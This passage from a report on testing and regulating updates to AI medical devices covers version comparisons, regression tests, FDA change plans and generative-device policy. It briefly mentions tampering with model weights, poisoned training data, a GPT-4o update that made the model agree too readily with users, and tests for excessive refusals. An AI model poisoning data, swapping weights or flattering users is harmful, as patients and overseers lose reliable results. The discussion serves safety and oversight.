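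It then sets acceptance limits, the results a version must reach before release. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) suggest a general rule that a new version may be worse than the old one by no more than a fixed margin on any measure and must be better on at least one. Their simulations used a margin of five percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity. That would be generous for collapsed lungs, since a five-point drop in sensitivity means ten more missed patients a month in a hospital with 200 cases a month.

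The margin should be based on the harm from a missed case, but the supply of test films limits how small it can be. If two versions disagree on 10% of diseased films, the manufacturer needs about 3,800 such films to measure the difference with a margin of error of one percentage point. At the invented hospital, where 2% of films are diseased, that would mean collecting about 190,000 ordinary films, so developers usually search archives for extra diseased films.

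Limits on acceptable performance loss have to be set before anyone sees the results, because afterwards it is easy to argue that a two-point loss doesn't matter. In the United States, these limits can also be part of a change plan that the FDA authorises in advance.

*Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* (2025) describes a city-wide programme in Moscow that used fixed limits. Testers required an AUC of at least 0.81, the lower end of the range for radiologists, and allowed no accuracy measure to fall more than 10% below the developer's claims. The first version scored 0.73 and failed. The developer revised it over the following month, and the next version scored exactly 0.81. The model later reached 0.94 and finished at 0.91, still well above the limit. This shows the weakness of a limit that ignores the previous version, since a model can get worse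 and still pass.

The Moscow testers repeated the accuracy test after changes to the model's design but considered it unnecessary after corrections to the code. Skipping the test in those cases seems unwise, because a code correction can change how the software prepares an image, and rerunning a test of 100 examinations takes little effort.

### Running both versions on the same films

Suppose the manufacturer has 1,000 test films showing a collapsed lung, from all five hospitals. Version 3.1 detects 920 of them and version 3.2 detects 900. The detection rate falls by two percentage points, compared with four at the invented hospital, which the update affects more than most.

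| | Version 3.2 catches it | Version 3.2 misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 3.1 catches it | 860 | 60 | 920 |
| Version 3.1 misses it | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The versions agree on 900 films, and those films say nothing about which version is better. The evidence lies in the other 100, which consist of 60 new errors and 40 repairs (cases the old version missed and the new one catches). If the versions were equally good, these films would split about evenly, like coin tosses. McNemar's test measures how far the split departs from that:

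(new errors − repairs)² ÷ (new errors + repairs) = (60 − 40)² ÷ 100 = 4.0

Two equally good versions would produce a value above 3.84 in only 5% of comparisons, so the loss just reaches the usual standard for statistical significance. A common correction for small samples lowers the value to 3.61, below that threshold, so the result is not decisive. If the manufacturer had tested the versions on two separate sets of 1,000 films and got the same totals, the equivalent statistic would have been only about 2.4. Testing both versions on the same films removes the variation that comes from one set being harder than the other.

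Statistical significance alone should not decide whether a version is released. The 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from almost zero to four points. If the acceptance limit is three points, version 3.2 fails, because the manufacturer cannot rule out a larger loss. With half as many films and the same proportions, the statistic would drop to 2.0 and the loss would no longer be significant, although the upper end of the interval would rise to nearly five points. A manufacturer that released every version without a significant loss could therefore get versions released more easily by testing on fewer films.

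Now suppose there are 40 new errors and 40 repairs. McNemar's statistic is zero and sensitivity stays at 92%, even though 80 patients get a different result. Forty benefit from the update, while the other 40 have a collapsed lung that the old version would have flagged but the new one misses.

The Norwegian mammography study by Larsen and colleagues gives a real example of this. For 200 interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds, the older version gave the top score to 90 of the earlier mammograms and the newer version to 89, but 23 cancers gained the top score and 24 lost it. Among the cancers found at screening, the 58 gains and 11 losses mentioned earlier give a McNemar statistic of 32, which leaves little doubt that the newer version was better at finding them. However, the newer version also gave the top score to 963 of the 3,071 women whom radiologists had recalled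 and found to be free of cancer, compared with 774 for the older version. Larsen and colleagues conclude that the net benefit in practice remains unknown.

Other updates change a tool's results far more. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (Royal College of Radiologists, 2026) describes an audit of a tool that measures lung nodules on CT scans. After an update, the old and new versions disagreed about the number of nodules in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the measured sizes differed enough to change the follow-up. The guidance doesn't name the product or give the number of scans, and disagreement alone doesn't show which version was right. But a hospital that compared only average nodule counts might have missed most of these differences.

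### Looking at groups of patients

A small overall loss in sensitivity can hide a large loss on one group of films. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 test films come from portable machines at the bedside, and these account for 30 of the 60 new errors but only five of the 40 repairs. Sensitivity then falls by 12.5 percentage points on the bedside films and rises slightly on the other 800. A radiologist who reviewed the 60 new errors would probably notice how many came from the bedside, even if nobody had planned to analyse those films separately.

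Checking many groups creates false alarms, since about one in 20 unchanged groups will show a significant difference by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The manufacturer should therefore name the important groups in advance. These should include every hospital whose films it used for earlier versions, because a test on new patients alone would miss the kind of forgetting that Wu and colleagues measured.

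Comparing versions is harder in small groups of patients. Codlin and colleagues divided their tuberculosis data into eight groups by age, sex and history of the disease. The newer version was significantly better only for older men who had had tuberculosis before, with an AUC of 0.72 compared with 0.63. For younger women with a history of tuberculosis, the AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.81, but only three of the 54 women in this group had a positive laboratory test. The fall could be due to chance or a serious fault, and finding out which would require more cases.

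The same study shows why a comparison has to use the threshold clinics will use. Most of the newer version's gain in AUC came at thresholds that would catch only 25% to 75% of tuberculosis cases. A screening programme designed to catch 90% of cases would have gained almost nothing from the update.

### Why new errors matter to clinicians

Clinicians who use a model for months learn where they can rely on it, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who has learned to trust a model's predictions about elderly patients. The developer replaces this 95% accurate model with one that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor keeps trusting the predictions for these patients and makes worse decisions about them.

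In a test of the idea, online workers played a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects were defective. A player could accept Marvin's answer or forgo some earnings to get a perfect one. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a player who always accepted would earn nothing on average. To profit, a player had to learn where Marvin went wrong, for example on blue squares.

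After 75 of the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For some players, the updated Marvin made errors only on kinds of objects it had already got wrong; it might, for example, now fail only on small blue squares. These teams earned more than they would have without an update. For others, the updated Marvin made errors on objects it used to judge correctly, and these teams did worse than with the old, less accurate Marvin. The paper shows the scores only as curves, so the size of the loss is hard to estimate.

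The players of the game learned the right answer after every round. A radiologist may wait weeks to find out that a film was misread, or never find out, so relearning a model's weak points could take much longer in a hospital. But radiologists can read the film themselves, while the players had no skill of their own to fall back on. The experiment also gave Marvin's errors a simple pattern. New errors scattered at random would still harm patients, but they would not mislead clinicians in the same way, because clinicians would have had no pattern to rely on.

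Bansal and colleagues propose a compatibility score, which is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. For the 1,000 films above, it is 860 ÷ 920, or 93.5%. When Bansal's team trained a simple model to predict deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000, the AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but the compatibility score was only 40%. Few manufacturers would release a model trained on 200 patients, so commercial updates are probably less disruptive.

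Developers can also train a new version for compatibility with the old one. Bansal and colleagues added a penalty to the loss function for errors on examples that the old version had classified correctly. A moderate penalty removed many new errors with little loss of accuracy, but a heavy one made the model noticeably less accurate. If new errors remain, the manufacturer can at least tell clinicians which kinds of film they affect.

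### Regression tests for language models

A regression test reruns a fixed set of cases after every change to find anything that used to work and no longer does. This is simple for a locked X-ray classifier but harder for a language model, because its answers vary from run to run, sometimes in ways that matter.

Suppose a model drafts visit summaries and omits a drug allergy from 10% of them. A tester takes 500 consultations that mention an allergy and compares one draft from the old version with one from the new. Even if the two versions are identical, the tester should expect about 45 apparent new errors and 45 apparent repairs. The tester therefore has to compare two runs of the old version first, to measure how often its drafts differ by chance.

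The tester can have each version summarise every consultation 20 times, then compare the share of faulty drafts for each consultation. The number of consultations limits what the test can prove, because 20 drafts about one patient show little about how the model handles other patients. The test should use the product's settings, because turning the randomness down makes the results easier to compare but can hide an error that patients would occasionally encounter.

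Because a fluent summary can still be wrong, the tester should write specific checks for each consultation, such as whether the summary mentions the patient's penicillin allergy. Software can apply some of these checks. If another language model applies the rest, the manufacturer has to keep that model's version fixed too, or a change in that model will look like a change in the product. Clinicians should read a sample of the summaries that passed as well as those that failed.

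Severe errors need their own limit, because the average score can improve while they become more common. Testing for them also takes many more runs. If 20 drafts contain no fatal dosing error, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, and it takes about 300 drafts without one to lower that upper bound to 1%.

No set of test cases covers everything a language model might do. OpenAI's tests of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, for example, did not measure how readily the model agreed with users. A medical manufacturer can reduce the risk of missing a change by including requests outside the product's main task, such as questions based on a false belief, and by turning every reported fault into a permanent test case. It should run the same set after a change to the prompt or to the supplier's model. For an X-ray classifier, the set can include the trigger tests described earlier.

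### Silent running and staged release

A version that passes on stored films can still fail in a hospital, where the images arrive through different software. In a silent trial, the new version processes each day's films alongside the old one, but clinicians see only the old version's results. A sudden jump in alerts or a batch of unprocessed films can reveal a faulty connection within a day.

The Royal College of Radiologists sets out a similar audit for software that detects collapsed lungs. While the software's results are still hidden from clinicians, staff compare them with the radiologists' reports and have experts settle the disagreements. Staff repeat the audit once clinicians can see the results. In the College's example, a rise in disagreement from 3% to 8% over two audits could prompt a review of the affected cases.

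When a hospital compares two versions, experts need to review only the films on which the versions disagree, since the rest don't help determine which is better. But the invented hospital would still need five months to see 1,000 collapsed lungs. A silent trial of a few weeks is good for checking the installation, but it includes too few collapsed lungs to test sensitivity well unless several hospitals pool their results. The hospital also has to decide beforehand who will review the disagreements and how soon. Otherwise, nobody might act when the hidden version flags a collapsed lung that had been missed.

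Silent running cannot show how clinicians respond to the new version, so the manufacturer then releases it in stages, perhaps to one hospital, then to five, then to all. The first sites should include the kinds of patients and equipment on which the model is most likely to make errors. Staging limits how many patients a fault can affect before someone notices it. OpenAI's GPT-4o update had little of this protection because it reached all users in about a day.

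Each stage should last long enough for a fault to show. The invented hospital misses 16 collapsed lungs in an average month, and that number varies by about four in either direction by chance. A month with 24 misses would suggest a fault but not prove one. Hospitals should also avoid changing other software during a stage. The College describes a breast-screening site where an upgrade to the mammography system tripled the share of women the AI flagged for recall, to nearly 50%. If the site had updated the AI in the same week, staff could easily have blamed the wrong change.

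### Small losses that add up

A model can slowly get worse even though each release passes its test. Suppose a new version passes if its sensitivity is no more than one percentage point below the previous version's. After ten approvals, sensitivity could have fallen from 92% to 82%, and the hypothetical hospital would miss 36 collapsed lungs a month instead of 16. Drug researchers use the term bio-creep for the same problem in drug trials, where a series of new drugs, each tested only against the last, can gradually become useless.

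Comparing every version with the first one would prevent this, but if the model improved to 97%, the manufacturer could then replace it with a version at 91%, since that is still within one point of the original.

Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated six approval rules in three scenarios. In the first, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one version to the next. In the second, the proposed versions improved for a while and then alternately worsened and improved. In the third, the developer kept retraining on a growing dataset. The table gives sensitivity.

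| Rule for approving an update | Gradual decline: final | Rise and fall: final | Growing data: final | Growing data: average over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | Not reported | 71.1% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
| Compare with the latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 95.6% | 84.0% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 95.8% | 84.5% |
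| Compare with all approved versions | 77.8% | 79.9% | 95.2% | 82.5% |
| The same, with credit for proven improvements | 77.7% | 79.9% | 95.4% | 82.5% |

Comparing a new version only with the latest one allowed bio-creep, with sensitivity and specificity falling by about the same amount. Comparing it only with the first version allowed earlier improvements to be lost. The last two rules avoided both problems. They require a new version to be acceptable against every version approved so far, and they limit the number of wrong approvals due to chance. Each test uses up part of a fixed allowance for error, which the manufacturer regains once the test is far enough in the past. Under the final rule, the manufacturer also regains some of the allowance whenever a version proves clearly better.

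In the growing-data scenario, all the rules that allowed updates ended at about the same sensitivity, but the strict ones took longer to get there. Under the strict rules, average sensitivity for patients was 82.5%, compared with 92.2% when the developer released every version immediately. Approving everything worked well only because nearly every new version was an improvement, which a regulator could not know in advance. Average sensitivity under the strict rules was only 1.5 points lower than under the simple comparison with the latest version.

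In another scenario, every proposed version improved by four points. According to the paper's text, one of the strict rules finished 4% behind the comparison with the latest version. In the results table, however, both finished at 80.2% and differed only in their averages, 75.7% against 77.1%.

These rules also assume that the patient population stays much the same. When Feng, Emerson and Simon let conditions change so that the better version later became the worse one, a strict rule ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) looks for rules that still limit errors when the population shifts. Even when the population is stable, the strict rules cannot control errors indefinitely without greatly slowing good updates. Feng, Emerson and Simon suggest that experts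 could review the model thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic rules used in between.

### Reusing the test films

A manufacturer learns something about the test films each time it tests a version and adjusts the model in response. After enough rounds, the model may perform better on those films than on new patients, even if nobody has cheated. Suppose a manufacturer tries 20 equally good versions, and any two of them disagree on 80 of the 1,000 diseased films. The highest-scoring version will score about 1.2 percentage points above the average through luck alone.

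The Moscow mammography results may include some of this effect. The model's AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.91 over repeated tests on the same 100 examinations, while the developer received reports and recommendations. With so few examinations, an AUC of 0.81 also has a margin of error of about 0.09. The model may well have improved, since an expert's monthly ratings of its results on new patients also rose. However, those ratings came from one radiologist at a time and dipped when a different person took over.

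A fresh test set for every version would solve the problem, but expert labels are expensive. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) examines how to reuse a test set safely. Whoever holds the test set tells the developer only whether the version passed, not its score or which cases it got wrong, so the developer learns very little from each test.

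Even a pass or fail result gives the developer some information, which may affect the next version. There is one possible first version, two possible second versions (one after a pass and one after a failure), four possible third versions, and so on, for a total of 31 over five rounds. The simplest safeguard is to divide the usual 5% error rate equally among them, so each version has to meet a standard of about 0.16%. With ten rounds there are 1,023 possible versions, and the standard becomes so strict that many good updates would fail.

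Feng, Pennello and colleagues make the standard less strict in two ways. When a version passes, its share of the allowed error carries over to later tests. Their methods also account for the similarity between successive versions, which makes the versions' chances of being wrongly approved overlap. In their experiments, these methods still controlled the rate of wrong approvals and accepted substantially more good updates than earlier methods did.

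A fixed test set helps a manufacturer find new errors and compare versions released years apart, but it gradually stops resembling current patients. A refreshed set reflects current patients and equipment, but its scores cannot be compared with last year's unless the manufacturer also runs the old version on the new films. A manufacturer that has the resources for both could keep a fixed set for regression tests during development and save a fresh set, held by people outside the training team, for the final decision on each major release.

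## When a changed model needs approval in the United States

A new version that passes its manufacturer's own tests may still need permission from the FDA before hospitals can use it. The manufacturer works through up to four steps:

1. It decides whether the software is a medical device. If not, the FDA does not review the change.
2. It decides whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or would greatly alter the intended use. If neither applies, it documents the change internally and can release the new version.
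3. It checks whether a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) covers the change. This is a plan for specified later changes that the FDA authorised in advance. If the manufacturer follows the plan, it can release the version without asking again.
4. Otherwise, it sends the FDA a new submission and waits for a decision.

### Software outside the FDA's authority

In 2016 Congress removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists administrative software, wellness products unrelated to disease, electronic patient records, and programs that only store, transfer or display certain data. Congress also excluded some clinical decision support software, which gives health professionals recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. This exclusion applies only if the software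 lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation.

The statute does not extend this last exclusion to software that analyses medical images, so the invented triage model is a device however clearly it shows the basis for its scores. The exclusion also does not cover a symptom checker for patients, because it applies only to recommendations to professionals.

The FDA updated its guidance on decision support in January 2026. According to Arnold & Porter, the agency considers whether the software supports a professional's judgement or replaces it, and whether the professional can check the reasoning. The Congressional Research Service cites the update as an example of a somewhat deregulatory approach.

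A new version could move a product across this line. For example, a tool might show doctors three treatment options with the evidence for each. If fine-tuning leads it to name one drug and leave out the evidence, doctors can no longer review the basis for its advice, and the tool may have unintentionally become a device. A manufacturer that relies on the exclusion should therefore check that it still applies to every new version, including one that changes only the prompt.

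Software outside the definition of a medical device can still harm patients. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that some tools for clinical documentation may fall outside the FDA's authority. The developer of a tool outside that authority would not need the FDA's permission to release an update, even if the update made the tool omit drug allergies from visit notes.

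### Changes that need a new submission

The test in the second step depends partly on how the device reached the market. Most of the roughly 1,450 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by June 2026 came through the 510(k) route.

| Route to market | Typical device | What a significant change usually needs |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Moderate risk, and substantially equivalent to a device already legally on sale | A new 510(k) |
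| De Novo classification | Low or moderate risk, with no equivalent device on sale | A new 510(k) |
| Premarket approval (PMA) | High risk, with clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness | A PMA supplement |

A 510(k) device needs a new clearance for any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" and for any major change to its intended use. Because of the word "could", the manufacturer cannot wait for proof of harm, and even a change it expects to be an improvement can require clearance. The test for a PMA device is broader and covers any change that affects safety or effectiveness, with some exceptions.

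Changing a model's decision threshold can also meet this test, even if its weights stay the same. A manufacturer that lowered the threshold as far as Rudolph and colleagues did would struggle to argue that the effect was insignificant.

The manufacturer decides whether a change needs approval. If it considers a change minor, it records the change and its reasons. The holder of a PMA also reports such changes to the FDA periodically, but a company with a 510(k) device generally does not. The FDA may therefore discover a poor decision only when it inspects the company or investigates a complaint. This may partly explain why Wu and colleagues found so few reports of retraining.

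### The three parts of a change plan

Without a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), a manufacturer that retrains its model every year might need a new clearance each time. The FDA proposed PCCPs as an alternative in 2019. According to Covington, the first plans appeared as early as 2020, and Congress wrote them into law in December 2022. The FDA issued its final guidance for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in 2024. Unlike the law, the guidance is not binding. The August 2025 edition keeps the same three parts.

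The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and the FDA authorises both together. The table applies the three parts to the invented triage model.

| Part of the plan | What the FDA recommends | Invented entry for the triage model |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, with the reason for each and how often to expect them | Retrain on new frontal chest films from adults, at most once a year, and release the same version to every hospital |
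| Modification protocol | Methods for managing data, retraining, testing and releasing updates, with acceptance limits set in advance | Run the old and new versions on the same films; release only if the 95% confidence interval rules out a sensitivity loss of more than three points |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks | Benefit: fewer missed cases at new hospitals. Risk: more missed cases at old ones. Safeguard: separate results for each hospital |

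The FDA recommends that the manufacturer link every planned change to a specific test in the protocol. A promise to "improve performance using new data" would be too vague because it does not specify the data, the amount of improvement or the test.

Manufacturers should also state in the plan whether people or software will make the changes, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The agency will consider plans for models that update automatically, but suggests that manufacturers limit how far such a model can change. A plan can allow different versions at different hospitals, which Wu and colleagues favoured, if the manufacturer explains which local conditions justify them.

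### Retraining inside and outside the plan

Version 3.2 fits the plan's description of modifications because the manufacturer added films from a new hospital but did not change the type of image, the patient population or the purpose. The version must also meet the limits in the protocol, but the earlier comparison on 1,000 films could not rule out a sensitivity loss of more than three points.

The manufacturer therefore cannot release version 3.2 under the plan. The FDA gives failure to meet performance criteria as an example of a deviation from a plan, and says that a significant change made outside the plan's terms will probably need a new submission. Selling the device after such a deviation would generally make it legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA could ask a court to stop the sales or seize the product. The manufacturer can keep selling version 3.1, because it does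 not have to use its plan.

Suppose the manufacturer adds more bedside films, retrains the model and gets a version that meets every limit. The plan covers this retraining, so the manufacturer can release the version without a new submission after documenting the results and updating the instructions for users as the plan requires.

A different retraining might teach the model to flag fluid around the lungs as well as air. The manufacturer would need a new 510(k) because the plan does not cover fluid, even if the new model used the same films and found collapsed lungs more accurately than before. Adding fluid to the original plan probably would not have avoided this. By law, planned changes must keep the device within its intended use, and the FDA considers most changes to a device's target conditions or patients too difficult to assess in advance.

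A plan can cover some changes only if the manufacturer anticipated them early enough. The FDA accepts that a plan may cover images from a new make of scanner, or better performance in a subgroup of the patients for whom it authorised the device. The invented plan mentions neither new equipment nor children. If the FDA had cleared the model only for adults, retraining it for children would extend its use to new patients rather than improve it for a subgroup.

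The protocol's test films could also be a problem, because the FDA says that test data should generally come from several sites other than those that supplied the training data. The manufacturer's 1,000 films came from the same five hospitals that helped to train version 3.2, so testing on them reveals little about how the model would perform elsewhere. A good protocol would add films from other hospitals and keep the original 1,000 to check for forgetting.

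### What the FDA sees after it authorises a plan

The FDA reviews the methods and limits in the manufacturer's plan in advance, but it does not normally review the results of each update before release. When a manufacturer later submits a change that the plan does not cover, it summarises the earlier updates so that the FDA understands the current device, but the FDA does not intend to reassess whether those updates were adequate. Patient safety therefore depends heavily on the limits in the original plan. A plan that compares each version only with the previous one could allow many small losses in performance to add up.

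The law guards against this only when another product is compared with the changed one. A company seeking a 510(k) must show that its device is equivalent to one already on sale. If that older device has a PCCP, the company must compare its product with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. An updated version can be used for comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission. This stops an unreviewed version from lowering the standard for competitors, but it does not limit how far the original product can decline under its own plan.

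Hospitals can check the user instructions to find out whether a device has a plan. The FDA recommends that manufacturers disclose it there because updates may change how the device performs. After each update, the manufacturer should describe the change, the data behind it and the device's current performance, perhaps in a version history. A hospital could use that information to decide whether to run its own comparison before installing the update.

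Neither the FDA's guidance nor the Congressional Research Service gives the number of devices that have a PCCP. The FDA's authorisation letters should name each plan by its title and version number, so a researcher could probably count the plans from public documents. The count would show how many manufacturers have permission to retrain in this way, but not how many have done so.

### Rules on tampering and version records

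An authorised plan does not stop an intruder from replacing the approved weights. In the same 2022 law that included the provision on PCCPs, Congress added cybersecurity requirements as section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. They apply to a "cyber device", which includes software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to attack. The Congressional Research Service expects many AI devices to meet this definition.

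The company applying to sell such a device must have processes that give reasonable assurance that "the device and related systems are cybersecure". It must also submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after release. The statute also requires a software bill of materials that covers software components, but it does not mention training data or weights. In February 2026, the FDA issued final guidance on device cybersecurity, partly to explain these duties.

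These rules are clearly meant to prevent attacks like the swapped weights file described earlier, since the intruder attacked the server that delivers updates. It is less clear whether they cover poisoned training data. Someone who relabels films in a hospital's archive acts before the new version exists, on a computer that may belong to neither the manufacturer nor its suppliers. A regulator could argue that a training database is a "related system", but the statute does not say so.

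The FDA addressed poisoning more directly in January 2025, in draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life, which names data poisoning among the threats that manufacturers should consider. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* reports that the agency was then interested in plans for monitoring devices after release, which would set out how a manufacturer detects changes in performance, looks for causes such as new kinds of input, and deploys corrections. The Congressional Research Service's account of June 2026 lists final guidance on PCCPs and cybersecurity but none on the wider AI life cycle, which suggests that the January 2025 guidance was still a draft. It would not bind manufacturers even if made final.

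Version records fall mainly under the FDA's quality system rule. A revised rule took effect on 2 February 2026 and incorporates ISO 13485, an international standard for medical device manufacturers. The FDA describes the standard's requirements as substantially similar to those of the old rule. Manufacturers must review, approve and document changes to a device's design, including changes under a PCCP and those too small to need a submission. The agency must refuse a plan in a PMA application if it finds that the company's manufacturing does not meet the quality rule. For a 510(k), it can refuse a plan if the failure could put people at serious risk.

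The rule does not require a manufacturer to hash its weights or freeze its training data. A company could therefore have a signed approval for version 3.2 but be unable to prove which file the approver tested. The detailed version record described earlier would provide that proof and help the manufacturer show an inspector that it had followed its PCCP.

The quality rule also depends on the manufacturer knowing when its device has changed. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that a design change triggers a new check after release, but a generative device's performance may drift without any distinct change. An unannounced update from a foundation model supplier creates a similar problem, because the device company cannot assess a change it does not know about.

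### The 2026 discussion paper on generative devices

The FDA has little experience of authorising generative AI. The Congressional Research Service wrote in June 2026 that the agency did not appear to have authorised any generative device, although it had given one patient-facing product a breakthrough designation. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) cites a counterexample, an UpDoc product that includes a language model and was cleared by the FDA in December 2025. The two sources may define "generative" differently, since Innolitics also describes the UpDoc product as a conversation built around a fixed protocol.

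On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper with 26 questions about how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. It covers changes to the underlying model, prompt, safety filters, user interface and the way the product retrieves information. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) summarises three sources of change: intentional changes by the manufacturer, a model that evolves passively, and updates by the supplier of a foundation model.

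The paper considers a range of controls for such changes, from documenting a change in the manufacturer's own quality system to getting the FDA's authorisation before making it. A PCCP would fall between the two, because the FDA would approve the method in advance and the manufacturer would apply it. One of the 26 questions is which changes should need only internal documentation.

The agency also suggests that the evidence it requires could depend on risk, judged by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. For example, advice on treating a poison ivy rash would rank low and advice on an insulin dose would rank high. According to Covington, requirements for managing changes could follow the same scale, but the FDA does not say which controls each level of risk would require.

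Before authorisation, the manufacturer would test the finished product on a set of clinical and safety tasks. After a change, it could repeat the tests and compare the results with the originals. According to Innolitics' summary, the proposed tests check for false reassurance, long conversations that drift beyond the product's purpose, and excessive refusals. Tests like these could catch several of the accidental changes that retraining causes in language models, if the manufacturer repeats the tests after every change.

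A PCCP is harder to write for a generative device because the manufacturer may not know what the model supplier will change. For example, a company whose device drafts visit summaries could plan to move to the supplier's next dated model if error rates on a fixed set of consultations stayed within set limits. The plan would specify the test precisely but include almost no detail about the change, and current guidance asks for both. Hall Render identifies this problem, which the FDA has not resolved.

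In 2024 Innolitics proposed running the same performance test every night to detect suppliers' unannounced updates, and asked the FDA whether this would be enough. Nightly tests would shorten the time a fault could go unnoticed, but they would detect it only after some patients had used the changed product.

### Confidential files from foundation model suppliers

A device company may have to show that its product is safe without knowing how the supplier trained the model it uses. The FDA suggests that suppliers could voluntarily send it a master file, a confidential set of documents about a model. If the supplier agreed, a device company could refer to the file in its own application, and the FDA's reviewers could read information that the device company never sees.

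According to Hall Render, such a file might describe the model's design, the origin of its training data, its known failures, its results for different groups of patients and the supplier's commitments about updates. Several device companies could use the same file, so the supplier would not have to answer the same questions repeatedly. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device company would still have to prove that its product was safe and effective.

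A master file could help the FDA's reviewers, but its effect on patient safety would depend on whether suppliers updated it as they released new versions of their models. Suppliers might also choose not to take part. Innolitics quotes the FDA as recognising that they have "limited incentive to disclose", but thinks they might participate to attract medical customers.

None of these ideas is current policy, and the FDA states that the paper does not address whether the agency already has the legal authority to act on them. Lenz thinks the proposals for testing before release fit existing procedures, while those for control after release may need new powers. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years, and that until then the FDA's decisions on individual products may set the practical rules. For AI devices in general, the agency published its first discussion paper in 2019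 and its final guidance on PCCPs only in 2024.

### Who should answer for a supplier's update

The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, a report from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society. One dispute is over who should be responsible when a product changes after a hospital has bought it.

Groups representing doctors and hospitals argue that technology companies should be responsible because they are best equipped to evaluate their own tools, Vaidya reports. In 2025, hospitals told the FDA that they agreed somebody should monitor AI devices after release, but that many hospitals lacked the resources to do it, MedTech Dive reported. A clinician who sees only the finished summary has no practical way to discover that a supplier has replaced the model.

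This argument is a strong reason not to blame clinicians, but it does not settle how to divide responsibility between the device company and the foundation model supplier. The FDA currently holds the device company responsible. That gives patients and hospitals one company to hold accountable, and it gives the company a reason to negotiate notice of updates before choosing a supplier. But a small device company may have little power to get those terms.

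Responsibility for an update could reasonably be divided between the supplier and the device company. The supplier controls the update, so it would have to give notice and keep the old version available. The device company would have to test the new version for its medical purpose, because the supplier may not know that a customer uses its general model to summarise hospital visits, and an update that helps most customers could harm that one use. The supplier could record its promises in the master file, but the file is voluntary, so the FDA could not use it to compel a supplier to make any.

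Industry groups have generally resisted broader powers for the FDA. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the device industry association AdvaMed argues the agency can already regulate these products before and after release, while the American College of Radiology wants it to update its procedures. Later that year, device groups took a similar position on monitoring, saying that the quality system rule is sufficient (RAPS, *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*). That position is reasonable for changes that manufacturers make themselves, but less convincing for a supplier's unannounced update, for the reason Lenz gives.

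### Whether monitoring can replace evidence before release

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a generative device before release if the manufacturer monitored it more closely afterwards. The manufacturer might repeat its original tests periodically, have clinicians review a sample of the device's answers from actual use, and watch for declining performance.

Innolitics strongly supports this exchange. It argues that a study before release measures one version on one group of patients, often months before the product goes on sale, and can cost enough to bankrupt a small company. Monitoring continues as the product changes and can reveal failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics helps companies obtain FDA clearance and would probably benefit from a quicker route to market, but it is right that a study of the first version provides little evidence about the fifth.

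The opposing concern is that monitoring finds a fault only after patients have encountered it. Suppose 50 hospitals like the invented one install a version with 88% sensitivity instead of 92%. If they pooled their results, a week's data would show about 280 missed collapsed lungs instead of the expected 187. Chance could hardly explain that difference, so monitoring would detect the fault, but only after about 93 additional patients had gone unflagged. A test on stored films could have revealed the loss before any patient was affected.

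The calculation also assumes that every hospital quickly compares the model's results with a reliable diagnosis. A hospital working alone might need months to notice the same fault, and errors in written advice are harder to count than missed findings on X-rays. Monitoring therefore substitutes better for early evidence when errors are easy to recognise, do limited harm and are quick to reverse, but it is a poor substitute for a test that could find a dangerous error before release.

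The FDA has suggested a similar exchange before, for devices whose effectiveness remains uncertain, but Lenz writes that in practice it has been reluctant to accept one. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks for examples of when a silent trial would provide enough evidence. The Chamber, whose members include device companies, model suppliers and health systems, also wants requirements to rise gradually with risk. Otherwise, it warns, companies may design products around the boundaries between categories rather than the danger to patients.

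Money and staff would also affect whether it is safe to accept less evidence before release in exchange for more review afterwards. If the FDA required less evidence and nobody paid for clinicians to review the product's answers after release, patients would be less protected. Arnold & Porter notes that the agency is asking how to divide the review work among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and professional bodies. Congress has told the FDA to report on whether it needs new powers to oversee the performance of AI devices after release.

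### Models built in academic hospitals

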